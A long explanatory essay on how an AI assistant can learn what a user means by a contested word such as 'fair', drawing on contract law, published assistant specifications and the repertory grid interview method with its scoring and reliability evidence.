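Davidson's account describes a speaker and a listener who can adjust to each other. Somebody who overhears the conversation, or reads a document months later, has less chance to adjust and few clues about the speaker. They mostly have to start from the ordinary meaning or from their own. An assistant may therefore need to use Ana's own meaning of a word when she makes a request, and her readers' meaning when she uses the same word in a document.

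Suppose she asks the assistant to write a bonus policy for her staff, and it writes, "The bonus pool will be divided fairly." Each employee may well read "fairly" in the way that suits them best. The one with the highest sales expects €6,000 as a reward for contribution. The one with the second-highest sales expects €4,000, because an equal split would pay them more than a split by sales or by need. The one with the lowest sales, who has two children, expects €6,000 on the basis of need. Together they expect €16,000 from a pool of €12,000.

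The assistant should use Ana's concept to decide what the policy provides, then express it in plain words, saying that bonuses are proportional to sales and stating a rule for months of leave. Using the common meaning instead would commit Ana to a division she doesn't want. Ana has authority over the substance of the policy, but not over how her employees will understand a word.

English and American courts generally interpret a contract by asking what a reasonable reader with the relevant background would take its words to mean, so a sense that Ana kept to herself would count for little. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International Sales*, a well-known case from 1960, a Swiss company had ordered "chicken" from a New York seller and received older birds, fit mainly for stewing. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant young birds for broiling and frying, but it lost because it had not shown that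 the contract used the word in this narrower sense. A contract can still give a word an unusual meaning if it includes a definition, which tells readers what the word means there, as the Humpty Dumpty passage did for Donnellan's readers.

Medical instructions leave even less room for personal usage. Suppose Ana calls every painkiller "aspirin". If she asks her assistant to add aspirin to the shopping list, it should understand that she means a painkiller, and might check which kind she wants. If she dictates a first-aid sheet telling staff to offer aspirin for headaches, the assistant should check the word with her before anyone relies on it. Staff won't know how she uses the word, and aspirin can be dangerous for people who are allergic to it or who take blood thinners.

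Some tasks affect other people even if only the user reads the output. Ana's proposal for the bonus pool, for example, affects three employees. Using her sense of "fair" still seems right, because owners normally decide how to distribute a bonus and she can explain her decision to her staff. But knowing what she means doesn't settle whether the assistant should do what she asks. Suppose she asks for a shortlist of "professional" applicants, and her past choices suggest that she applies the word to people without a foreign accent. Even if the assistant has understood her correctly, it should refuse to sort applicants that way, and in many countries the law would forbid it.

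### What developers tell their models to do

Companies that build assistants have published rules on interpreting users, and these mostly favour the speaker's meaning. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just the specific instructions they receive. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

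*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use a user's history to adjust its answers, but should not overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. If Ana divided bonuses by sales for two years but wrote this year that she wanted a fair division and that everyone had worked equally hard, the assistant should not let the past bonuses outweigh that remark.

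The new Spec also warns against two opposite mistakes, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in situations the user did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, without treating what it predicts they will decide as something they have already decided. So if the assistant predicts that Ana would, on reflection, want to scale up the sales of the employee who was on leave, it can propose this and give the reason, but it should not quietly change the figures.

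Some months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had given a reason for deferring to users. It says that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The passage is about obedience, but the same worry applies to interpretation. A company that fixed one meaning of "fair" for more than a billion users would be taking a side in many arguments about fairness.

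Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its assistant Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

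Anthropic's constitution also describes "background desiderata", which are unstated standards that an answer should meet and that the user might not mention even if asked about their goals. Anthropic's example is a programmer who expects Claude to stay in the programming language they are already using. Ana's sense of "fair" works in much the same way, because she relies on it without thinking to explain it. The constitution recognises a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which supports using her sense for her own bonus pool. Claude does not act on behalf of her employees, whom Anthropic calls non-principals, but it should give weight to their interests and be honest with them. This fits the distinction between Ana's private request and a policy that her staff will rely on, though Anthropic does not draw it in terms of word meaning.

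A business's meaning might count as well as the user's. Both companies let businesses build products on their models and, within limits, direct how the models behave there. If Ana used an assistant inside a payroll program, the program's maker might have instructed it to treat "fair pay" as pay at the market rate. Anthropic says Claude should generally follow such an instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. Ana would then get the software company's definition, perhaps without knowing it. The assistant could prevent this confusion by stating the definition in its answer.

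The published examples offer limited help with words like "fair". Hardly anyone would dispute the intended reading of the request about the essay or the one about the programming language once it was explained. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach little about hard cases. The rules are also aims that the models may not always meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

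### Bounds on personalization

Hannah Rose Kirk, Bertie Vidgen and colleagues proposed a framework for limiting how far an assistant adapts to each user, in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). They expect personalization to save users effort, give them more control, and serve people whose views a single standard leaves out. They also expect it to threaten privacy, reinforce users' biases, make people overly dependent on their assistants and deepen political polarization. They do not leave the limits to users, because much of the benefit goes to the user while some of the harm, such as polarization, falls on everyone else.

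The framework has three levels. Governments set restrictions that no company or user can remove, such as a ban on illegal content. Companies add their own restrictions and requirements for the models they provide. Users can then adapt the assistant within those limits. The law would prevent the assistant from selecting "professional" applicants for Ana if she used the word to mean people with a native accent. A company might decide that its assistant must never call a dose of medicine "safe" just because it meets a user's own definition. Neither level would restrict what Ana means by "fair", so she could define it herself.

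This division of authority is sensible and resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic now publish. But limits on what an assistant may produce do not determine whose meaning a document should follow. A notice promising staff that the pool "will be divided fairly" is legal and would violate few companies' rules, but it could still leave three people expecting €4,000 more than Ana has to give.

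## How does a repertory grid work?

An assistant has to find out what Ana means by "fair" before it can act on that meaning, and Durstewitz and Buehler's experiment suggests that asking her for a definition may not be enough. In a *repertory grid*, an interview method that the American psychologist George Kelly published in 1955, the interviewee instead compares concrete examples, describes the differences between them, and rates every example on each difference. The ratings form a table of numbers that a researcher can use to compare one person's use of a word with another person's, or with an assistant's.

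Kelly thought that people, rather like scientists, form expectations, test them, and revise them when events prove them wrong, though they sometimes find ways to avoid being proved wrong. As Winter (2026) explains in *Personal Construct Psychology*, Kelly believed that people base these expectations on *constructs*, two-ended distinctions such as "exciting" against "dull". Each person has a unique system of constructs, some more general than others, although people with similar backgrounds may have much in common. Kelly also thought that close relationships depend on understanding how the other person sees things, and this is roughly the understanding Ana needs from her assistant.

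A construct's meaning depends on both of its ends. If Ana contrasts "fair" with "arbitrary", she is drawing a different distinction from someone who contrasts it with "greedy", even if both would approve of the same bonus.

### The interview

In Kelly's original test, people compared others who were important to them. In an example from the George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods*, someone compares themselves, their mother and their father, and says that they and their mother trust people while their father is suspicious of people's motives. "Trusting versus suspicious" is then one of this person's constructs.

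The cases in a grid are called *elements*, and they don't have to be people. Ana's could be six ways of dividing the bonus pool: equally, by sales, by hours worked, by seniority, by need, or as the manager chooses. The interviewer shows her three of these and asks for an important way in which two are alike but differ from the third. If shown equal shares, sales and need, she might say that equal shares and need both ignore results. The interviewer then asks for the contrast, and she might say that dividing by sales "rewards results". *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition*, a 2026 study that used this procedure with mothers, calls the description given first the emergent pole and its contrast the implicit pole.

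Short labels can be vague, so a careful interviewer asks what they mean. In *Change in self-construal*, a 2024 study of women admitted to a mother and baby unit, participants had to describe each end in detail and give examples of behaviour. Ana might explain that by "results" she means sales rather than, say, satisfied customers.

Ana next rates all six divisions from 1 ("ignores results") to 5 ("rewards results"). The interviewer then picks another three divisions and repeats the process until Ana has little to add. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020) advises stopping when three sets in a row produce no new construct. According to the George Kelly Society, new information tends to level off at around 15 to 20 constructs and a similar number of elements. Ana's grid is much smaller to keep the arithmetic short.

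Ana might never use the word "fair" in these comparisons, but the interviewer can add it as a construct. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025) used a similar method for another contested distinction. Participants practised on a cat, a fish, a dog and an elephant, then compared eight real or imagined military uses of human-machine systems. They also rated all eight on a construct the researchers supplied, "morally permissible" against "morally wrong". This part of the interview took about an hour. A person's ratings on a supplied construct show which cases they apply the word to, and their own constructs suggest why.

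Ana's finished grid might look like this:

| Rating of 1 | Equal | Sales | Hours | Seniority | Need | Manager's choice | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Fair |
| Ignores results | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Rewards results |
| Depends on judgement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | Follows a fixed rule |
| Causes arguments | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Keeps the peace |

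### How alike are two rows?

The "fair" and "rewards results" rows look similar, and a *match score* measures how similar they are. For n elements on a scale from 1 to k, the formula is:

match = 100 × (1 − sum of absolute differences / (n(k − 1)))

The bottom of the fraction is the largest possible total difference, which for six divisions on a 1-to-5 scale is 6 × 4 = 24. Ana's "fair" row is 2, 5, 4, 2, 1, 3 and her "rewards results" row is 1, 5, 3, 2, 1, 4. They differ by one point each on equal shares, hours and manager's choice, a total of 3, so the match is 100 × (1 − 3/24) = 87.5 per cent.

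Now suppose an assistant rates the same divisions by its default sense of "fair" and gives 5, 3, 4, 3, 4 and 1. Its ratings differ from Ana's by 3, 2, 0, 1, 3 and 2, a total of 11, so the match is only 54.2 per cent. Ana and the assistant give the same rating only to dividing by hours.

A match of 54.2 per cent is slightly worse than chance. Two people choosing ratings at random, with each number from 1 to 5 equally likely, would differ by 1.6 points on average and so match at about 60 per cent. An assistant could also score 70.8 per cent against Ana's "fair" row by giving every division a 3, which would not distinguish between them at all. It therefore helps to look at the correlation as well, which measures whether two rows rise and fall together. The correlation is 0.89 between Ana's "fair" and "rewards results" rows, but −0.27 between her "fair" row and the assistant's.

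A high match doesn't prove that two constructs mean the same thing. In one grid from *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* (2025), a participant compared six incidents that an organization had dealt with. Their ratings for "hard skills" against "soft skills" were identical to their ratings for "weak leadership" against "strong leadership", a match of 100 per cent. Perhaps they thought that good leaders rely on soft skills, or perhaps none of these six incidents happened to separate the two constructs. Similarly, Ana's grid shows that she tends to call a division fair when it rewards results, but not that this is all she means by "fair". She gave dividing by hours a 4 for fairness and only a 3 for rewarding results, so effort may count too.

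### Clusters and maps

With four rows, Ana can compare the constructs by eye. Larger grids need a summary, and the two most common kinds are clusters and maps.

Clustering puts similar rows next to each other. A program joins the two rows that match most closely, then adds the next closest row, and continues until it has arranged the whole grid. It can also reverse a construct, because it makes no difference which end gets the 1. For example, "rewards results" matches "keeps the peace" at only 37.5 per cent, but matches the opposite end, "causes arguments", at 79.2 per cent. In Ana's grid, the program would join "fair" and "rewards results" first, then add "causes arguments", and finally "depends on judgement".

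So Ana expects the divisions that reward results to cause arguments, which would explain why she might choose equal shares in a year when two employees have quarrelled. The interviewer could check this by adding "the division I would choose this year" as a seventh element. Campbell, Eley and McAllister (2016), in *How Do Allied Health Professionals Construe the Role of the Remote Workforce?*, used a similar method with Australian health workers. The elements were jobs, including each person's current job, their ideal job, and that of someone successful in a remote area. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible, the remote job was 0.14 from the ideal job of a participant they call Ben and 0.65 from Teagan's. If Ana's choice for this year were close to equal shares, which she rated only 2 for fairness, the assistant would have separate evidence of what she prefers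 and what she means by "fair".

The usual method for drawing a map is *principal components analysis*. Each construct becomes an axis and each element a point, so Ana's six divisions are points in a space with four dimensions. To draw them on a flat map, the program finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible. These two directions become the axes of the map. Gaines and Shaw, in *Computer Aided Constructivism*, apply this method to a grid of nine ways of learning, such as lectures and seminars, rated on seven constructs. The two directions account for 57.3 and 24.8 per cent of the variation, so the flat map leaves out less than a fifth of it.

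A flat map of Ana's grid would keep about 98 per cent of the variation. "Fair" and "rewards results" would point in nearly the same direction. "Follows a fixed rule" would be almost at right angles to "rewards results", because whether a division follows a rule is almost unrelated to whether Ana thinks it rewards results. The map doesn't show the ratings behind it, so users may find it hard to see why two points are close together. Gaines and Shaw address this by letting users remove an element or construct and see how the picture changes.

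### Computers as interviewers

Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw have written grid software for decades. Shaw's 1978 program PEGASUS conducted the whole interview. It borrowed techniques from ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by putting the user's own phrases into its replies. PEGASUS worked without understanding what a construct meant, because it put the person's words into prepared questions and compared the numbers.

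*RepGrid Manual* (Gaines and Shaw, 2021) describes a current version of this interview. The user enters at least six elements, and the program presents them in sets of three to draw out four constructs. When two constructs match above 80 per cent, the program prompts the user for a new element that would separate them. In the manual's example, a user called Arthur has rated ways of learning so that the "self-organised" ones are mostly also "flexible". Prompted for one that is self-organised but rigid, he thinks of a programmed text, a textbook that takes the reader through a fixed series of steps.

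The same question would help Ana, whose "fair" and "rewards results" rows match at 87.5 per cent. The program would ask for a division that rewards results but is unfair, or one that is fair but ignores results. She might remember the employee who spent half the year on parental leave, a case her written definition would probably have missed, and add "by sales, with no allowance for leave". If she gives this a 5 for rewarding results and a 2 for fairness, the total difference between the rows rises from 3 to 6, now over seven elements, and the match falls to 78.6 per cent.

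The program also looks for elements that are too similar. Across Ana's four constructs, equal shares and division by seniority match at 87.5 per cent, so the program would ask how they differ. She might answer that seniority "rewards loyalty", which gives her another construct. A chatbot could have this conversation more naturally, but the method of looking for cases that distinguish two ideas is nearly fifty years old.

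### Comparing two people's grids

In the 1980s, engineers used grids to collect knowledge for *expert systems*, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. When they interviewed several specialists, they often found that the same word meant different things to different people. Shaw and Gaines (1989), in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, distinguish four possibilities:

| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
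|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | Consensus | Conflict |
| **Different words** | Correspondence | Contrast |

Ana and her assistant are in conflict over "fair". If the assistant's ratings for "merit-based" were close to Ana's ratings for "fair", the two terms would be in correspondence. The assistant would then not need to learn a new concept, only that what it calls "merit-based" is roughly what she calls "fair".

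To tell these cases apart, Shaw and Gaines have two experts agree on a set of elements and then make grids separately. A construct in one grid that closely matches a differently named construct in the other is a case of correspondence. In the *exchange* that follows, each expert fills in a copy of the other's grid with the ratings removed. If their ratings on a construct agree, they use its words in the same way, and if not, they are in conflict. Shaw and Gaines count a match above 80 per cent as agreement, one below 70 as disagreement, and anything in between as uncertain.

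They tried this with geographers who specialised in mapping techniques. One geographer rated 11 techniques on 12 constructs from a colleague. Although the two worked very closely together, their ratings matched above 80 per cent on only four constructs. The best match was on whether a technique used "interval data" or "nominal data" (roughly, measurements or categories). Their ratings on that construct differed by three points on one technique and one point on another, a total of four out of a possible 44, which gives a match of 90.9 per cent. Five constructs fell below 70 per cent.

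One of the two lowest matches, at 47.7 per cent, was for "requires no model" against "requires a model". The geographers disagreed, for example, about whether a technique called probability mapping required a model. When the researchers asked why, the explanation depended on what one means by "model". Since two specialists in the same field differed over a technical term, it would be unsurprising if Ana and an assistant differed over "fair".

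The evidence for correspondence is less convincing. When the geographers made their own grids, 10 of one geographer's 16 constructs had a match above 80 per cent among the other's 18. But the program picked the best match for each construct and could reverse their poles, so it had many chances to find a similar row by luck. It also matched "new technique" against "old technique" with "not widely used" against "widely used", at 86.5 per cent. "New" and "not widely used" don't mean the same thing, though new techniques may well be less widely used.

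An exchange also can't show why two people's ratings differ. In another of Gaines and Shaw's examples, Arthur and a colleague called Mary rate nine ways of learning on the same seven constructs. Their ratings match at 74.6 per cent overall and completely for film, but at only 57.1 per cent for video tape. Gaines and Shaw point out that one of them may be imagining students watching prepared material, while the other imagines students recording their own experiences. If Ana and her assistant disagreed about dividing by need, they might similarly mean different things by need, such as a low salary or an illness in the family. Describing each division in full, with the amounts and each employee's circumstances, would prevent some of this confusion.

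### Could an exchange test an assistant's understanding?

The exchange could be adapted to test whether an assistant has understood Ana. This proposal changes the procedure slightly, because the geographers gave their own ratings and did not try to guess each other's.

Ana would first rate the six divisions for fairness without showing the assistant. The assistant, which might have helped her with earlier bonuses, would then rate the divisions itself, to show its default judgement of fairness, and predict Ana's ratings, to show what it has learned about her.

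Suppose the assistant has concluded that by "fair" Ana means "by sales", and predicts ratings of 1, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 3. This matches her row at 83.3 per cent, which would count as consensus by Shaw and Gaines's standard. But half of the remaining difference comes from dividing by hours, which Ana rated 4 and the assistant predicted she would rate 2, because it missed that she cares about effort. The individual differences are more useful than the total because they show the assistant what to ask about next.

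The test should include divisions that Ana and the assistant have never discussed, or the assistant could pass by repeating what she told it. It also needs baselines to compare the score with. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) has a similar design without a grid. A language model interviewed each participant, who then answered 25 questions about dilemmas. Another model received some or all of the interview and tried to predict the answers, and the researchers compared its accuracy with two baselines that used no interview. For Ana, suitable baselines would be the assistant's default row, which scores 54.2 per cent, and a row of 3s, which expresses no opinion and scores 70.8 per cent. A prediction that scored 75 per cent would be well above the default but only slightly above the row of 3s. The highest score we could reasonably expect depends on how closely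 Ana would match her own ratings if she repeated them later.

Ana could also try to predict the assistant's ratings. Since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, she would probably expect ratings close to her own. If she saw that the assistant gave equal shares a 5 and dividing by sales a 3, she would know about the difference before it affected anyone's pay. Rating six divisions on one construct should take her only a minute or two, much less than a full interview.

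### What a grid can miss

The results depend heavily on the elements. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* gives an example: if every chart participants see is black, none of them will come up with a construct about colour. If Ana's grid had contained only division by sales, by seniority and by need, her "fair" and "rewards results" rows would have been identical. Shaw and Gaines accept that a grid may leave out critical cases and so only approximates a concept. Asking for new elements helps, but the person still has to think of them.

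A rating in the middle of the scale can also be ambiguous. Ana gave the manager's choice a 3 for fairness. She might mean that it is moderately fair, that it is very fair under a good manager and very unfair under a bad one, or that she has no idea. Some constructs don't apply to every element. Gaines and Shaw give the example of "has sandy beaches" against "has stony beaches", which may matter when someone chooses between seaside resorts but is meaningless for a mountain resort. Their software lets users mark a rating as inapplicable. In the manual, they test using the midpoint instead and find that clustering still recovers the structure of a simple example. But this would not help an assistant that needs to know what Ana meant by her 3.

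Some distinctions have more than two ends. For example, the three senses of "fair" (equal, earned and according to need) don't fit on one line. Gaines and Shaw show that several two-ended constructs can together represent a distinction with three ends, so Ana could give each division separate ratings for how equal it is, how far it is earned and how far it meets needs. But the interviewer has to notice that the distinction has three ends, and may miss this if the grid has only a single row from "unfair" to "fair".

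A concept can also depend on several features without requiring any one of them. Gaines and Shaw illustrate this with the concept of art, using eleven features listed by the philosopher Berys Gaut. An ideal work of art is beautiful, expressive, skilful and so on, but a work can lack some of these features and still be art. They rate Marcel Duchamp's bicycle wheel as unexpressive, simple and low in skill, but also as creative and intended as art. If Ana's concept of fairness were like this, perhaps none of her other rows would closely match "fair", even if she applied the word consistently.

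Ana's concept might also include a condition. She may think sales should decide the bonus, but only once everybody earns enough to live on. If all three of her employees earn enough this year, her six ratings would not show this condition. She could easily mention it if the interviewer asked about her ratings, and some personal construct psychologists think such explanations matter more than the numbers. Winter reports one complaint that quantitative uses of the grid "have given Kelly a very bad name", but thinks abandoning them would be as limiting as relying on them too much, since a grid combines people's own words with their ratings.

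## How reliable are repertory grids?

Ana's grid records how she saw six ways of dividing a bonus on one afternoon. If an assistant is going to use the grid next year, it matters whether she would fill it in the same way again. Psychologists usually check this by repeating a measurement and correlating the two sets of results. The correlation is the measurement's *test-retest reliability*, where 1 means perfect repetition and 0 means the first results don't help predict the second.

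When someone completes a grid twice, some parts may repeat while others change. Ana might come up with the same constructs but rate the divisions differently, or change many ratings while those for "fair" and "rewards results" still correlate. Even a grid that repeated perfectly might poorly predict what she calls fair when she has real money to hand out. Researchers who call grids reliable have often tested only one of these things.

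### Do the same constructs come up again?

*The Repertory Grid* (Yorke, 1983), a doctoral thesis that critiques the method, covers much of the early evidence. Kelly relied on preliminary work by Hunt, who had students compare people from two different lists of roles. About 70 per cent of their constructs came up with both lists. In 1961 Fjeld and Landfield asked students to repeat the exercise after two weeks and found correlations near 0.80, even when the students compared different people the second time.

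People therefore seem to draw on fairly steady distinctions. But as Yorke points out, an interview can also miss the same things every time. The 14 science teachers were in their probationary year and could lose their place in the profession if they failed to control a class, yet only two of their 27 grids contained a construct about discipline. One of these came from a teacher who could hear a noisy class next door during the interview. At the end of the year, in a quiet room, he produced no such construct, though he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment and afterwards said that he had serious discipline problems.

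Ana's grid could likewise leave out parental leave twice and still look perfectly reliable. A longer interview might help. When Yorke used a second procedure to find each teacher's most important construct, it came from the last third of the interview 16 times and from the first third only eight (ties counted more than once). An interviewer who stopped early would have missed many of these constructs.

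### Do people give the same ratings?

Fjeld and Landfield also had students place 15 acquaintances on 15 constructs, choosing either end, "not able to decide" or "not applicable". Two weeks later, 83 per cent of the placements were the same, which is close to the 88 per cent that Marti and colleagues found within one session.

Numerical ratings give people more room to shift. Yorke measured stability by dividing the total change by the largest change possible from the original ratings, then subtracting the result from 1. Ana's ratings for "fair" were 2, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 3. These could move by at most 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2 points, a total of 19. If she later gave 2, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 4, three ratings would have moved by one point each, and her stability would be 1 − 3/19, or 0.84.

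The science teachers rated their grids again after about four days, and their median stability was 0.75. At the end of the year, the 11 who repeated a second grid had a median of 0.81. Someone who answered at random on a five-point scale would score about 0.5, so a stability of 0.75 is only halfway from random answers to perfect repetition. If the original ratings were spread evenly over the scale, that would mean ratings moved by an average of 0.8 points.

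Stability depends on what people rate. Nine teachers who rated pupils they had chosen themselves had stabilities from 0.83 to 0.89, while four who rated general teaching situations had stabilities from 0.55 to 0.83. The groups are tiny, but the result makes sense, since a teacher can picture a particular pupil more easily than "a practical lesson". Ana would probably rate a division more consistently if it were set out in euros for her three employees than if it were described as "by need".

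Yorke found little sign that extreme ratings are more stable than moderate ones. Constructs on which a teacher's ratings were widely spread were, on the whole, about as stable as others. The teacher who used the ends of the scale most seemed mainly to want to finish the interview, and his second grid was the least stable of its group. So Ana's 5 for dividing by sales may be no more settled than her 4 for dividing by hours.

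### Does the structure of a grid repeat?

An assistant might still be able to use a grid if its ratings changed somewhat but the relationships between constructs stayed stable. Researchers test this stability by comparing all the relationships in one grid with those in a later one.

Estimates of reliability vary a great deal. In a 1970 study by Gathercole and colleagues, 53 people repeated a grid of eight elements and eight constructs within a single session. The median score was 0.72, but individuals ranged from 0.08 to 0.91. Mair and Boyd waited two weeks before repeating the test and looked at how constructs related to descriptions such as "like my father". They found averages between 0.43 and 0.72, with individuals ranging from −0.56 to 0.93. Yorke put the middle of all such findings at roughly 0.60.

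A later study is more encouraging. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed 20 primary school teachers three times over a year. On average, the relationships between each teacher's constructs correlated at 0.77 with those from 12 months earlier. This is the best available evidence that the way a person connects ideas can last for a year, the interval that matters for Ana's assistant, but it comes from only 20 people thinking about a limited subject.

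Smith also tested two summary measures. *Intensity* is the average squared correlation between constructs, so it is high when they all rise and fall together. The other measure is the share of a grid's variation that its first principal component explains. Over the year, their retest reliabilities were 0.87 and 0.73 respectively. In another study, 82 Spanish and American participants completed grids on four occasions. The typical retest correlation for measures of this kind was 0.85 over periods of up to a month.

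Those are good figures for a psychological measure, but an assistant can learn almost nothing from them about what Ana means. Someone who called equal shares fair and shares by sales unfair could have the same Intensity. Psychologists aren't sure what the measures capture either. Smith found a correlation of 0.89 or more between Intensity and the first component's share, but *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* reports a correlation of only 0.25 among the 82 participants.

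Group averages can also make individuals' grids look more stable than they are. In favour of grids, researchers often quote a stability of 0.95 over nearly eight months, from a 1976 study by Sperlinger. Participants rated themselves and 11 other people, and Sperlinger calculated the distance between each participant's self-rating and their rating of each other person. The 0.95 is for distances averaged over all participants. When Sperlinger calculated a correlation for each of the 18 people who completed both grids, the average was 0.57, and four people's correlations were between −0.06 and 0.18. Yorke suggests that the averaged distances reflected nearly everyone's tendency to see themselves as close to people they like and distant from those they don't. An assistant needs to know how stable Ana's own grid is, and it might be as unstable as those four people's.

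### Is a low correlation a fault?

Many personal construct psychologists would reply that grids should not be expected to be highly reliable. Kelly described people as "a form of motion" and expected their constructs to change. Bannister and Mair argued in 1968 that a good method should show predictable change as well as predictable stability. Bell (1990) adds in *Repertory grids as mental tests* that critics take their ideas of reliability and validity from theories of standard psychological tests. But Bell agrees that a method used in important decisions about people should reflect their thinking accurately.

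Repertory grid results can differ between sittings because the person has changed. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* describes a client called Daniel, whose ratings of himself and of his ideal self correlated at −0.84 before therapy and 0.40 afterwards. His social life and symptoms had improved too. A method that gave the same result both times would have missed the change in how he saw himself compared with his ideal.

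But change can't explain why people are inconsistent within an hour. Gathercole's participants probably didn't change their views of the people in their grids between one grid and the next, yet half of them scored below 0.72. If change were the main cause of low correlations, the correlations should also fall steadily as the interval grows. One study of 59 children did find lower consistency after longer gaps, most of them under a week. But a study of many different grid measures found that the consistency of most did not decline over three weeks, though it was low to begin with (a median of 0.53). Smith's teachers were about as consistent over a year as other people have been over days. These studies used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency over short periods is noise.

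With three measurements, researchers can estimate how much of the difference between results is noise and how much is real change, because noise affects every pair of results equally while change builds up over time. Suppose a group's results correlate at 0.65 between January and June, 0.65 between June and December, and 0.60 between January and December. The reliability of a single measurement is then (0.65 × 0.65) / 0.60, or about 0.70. Dividing the January to December correlation by this reliability gives about 0.85, the estimated correlation between people's underlying views in January and December. The calculation assumes that the amount of noise is the same each time and that the changes in each half of the year are unrelated.

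Six ratings from one person are too few for this calculation, so Ana's assistant would do better to ask her. If she gave dividing by hours a 4 last year and gives it a 2 now, the assistant can show her both ratings. She might say she misread the question, or that she has since noticed that paying by the hour rewards slow work. The second answer suggests that her concept has changed. People can invent reasons for a slip, but a real change should also affect her views on related cases, such as overtime.

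If Ana repeats the interview with her old constructs, the assistant can compare her ratings but will miss any distinction she has started to draw since. If she starts over, it may find the new distinction but can't compare her ratings with the earlier ones. The manual's solution for Daniel was to reuse the old grid, even though this would miss new distinctions. A short interview could do some of both by repeating a few old ratings and then asking for new cases.

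The first interview may also have changed Ana's mind. Several of Yorke's teachers said the grid had made them think about their work in new ways, and the constructs of the 82 Spanish and American participants became somewhat more tightly connected each time they repeated the task. Ana might work out part of her view of fairness while answering the questions. That could be good for her, but the assistant would be wrong to assume she had held the view all along.

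### Are questionnaires more reliable?

A standard value questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, such as how important security or achievement is to them. Some reports put the retest correlations of these questionnaires at around 0.65. If that is right, repertory grids are about as reliable. A 1977 review by Fransella and Bannister gave a typical range of 0.60 to 0.80 for the relationships between constructs.

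The two kinds of figure don't measure quite the same thing, though. A questionnaire's retest correlation is usually calculated across people. For example, in *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*, Wu, Chen and Huang (2025) developed 25 statements about how far a person has taken up a given value, and 184 adults answered them twice, five weeks apart. A high correlation here means that people who scored above others the first time did so again. The figures for the relationships in a grid instead describe whether one person's answers keep the same pattern.

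Yorke cites a closer comparison from 1969, in which a personality questionnaire had a retest reliability of 0.93 and a grid based on similar traits had only 0.68. The tasks still differed, but fixed questions probably make answers easier to repeat. They also leave out whatever their designer didn't think of. From a value questionnaire, an assistant could reliably learn that Ana cares about achievement, but not whether she would scale up the sales of someone on leave.

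### Do grids remove the interviewer's influence?

Some researchers choose grids because people supply their own constructs. Burke, Misstear and Hennessy (2022), in *An exploration of the professional identity of clinical academics*, write that the technique "essentially eliminates interviewer bias". They interviewed ten doctors who combine clinical work with research, and took precautions against bias. Each doctor chose six to eight colleagues to compare and kept their names secret, and software randomly picked which three to compare each time.

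But the interviewer still asked every question "with respect to successful clinical academic practice", and checked that the answers related to it. After the doctors ran out of constructs, the interviewer offered five more, based on job descriptions, funders' criteria and a pilot interview, which the doctors could change or reject. They included being an effective teacher, a strong collaborator and active in public outreach. Teaching, collaboration and outreach then appeared among the study's 20 themes, and the group considered teaching and collaboration to be among the six most important. The doctors might well have raised these themes without prompting, but the design makes it hard to tell. Two researchers also sorted the constructs into themes and agreed on about 90 per cent of them. Their agreement shows that they applied the same scheme, but the scheme could still be biased.

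The procedure influences people's answers even when the interviewer says very little. Kelly chose some sets of three on purpose, such as a threatening person, a brother and a former friend, to bring out ideas about threat. *A comparison of triadic and dyadic methods of personal construct elicitation* (Caputi) reports a study in which 24 people made two grids with the same elements, one by comparing them in threes and the other by comparing them in pairs. Comparing in threes produced a wider variety of constructs. Using a computer doesn't remove the influence, since somebody has to program the questions. At best, a grid makes the influence easier to see, because a reader can check which cases and questions the person was given.

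### Whose constructs should the grid use?

Extreme ratings are poor evidence that a construct means much to the person using it, as the example of the teacher in a hurry showed. Researchers in several early studies found that people gave more extreme ratings on their own constructs than on ones a researcher supplied, and took this as a sign that people's own constructs meant more to them. But in a 1970 study by Warr and Coffman, 31 students rated the same 12 people on both kinds of construct, and their ratings were about equally extreme.

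Supplied constructs may be more repeatable than people's own. In one study, a measure of how many independent distinctions people draw had a reliability of 0.86 over a week with supplied constructs and 0.76 with people's own. Gathercole's group found a difference in the same direction, but they had supplied constructs to psychiatric patients and elicited them from everyone else, so the difference may come from the participants rather than the type of construct.

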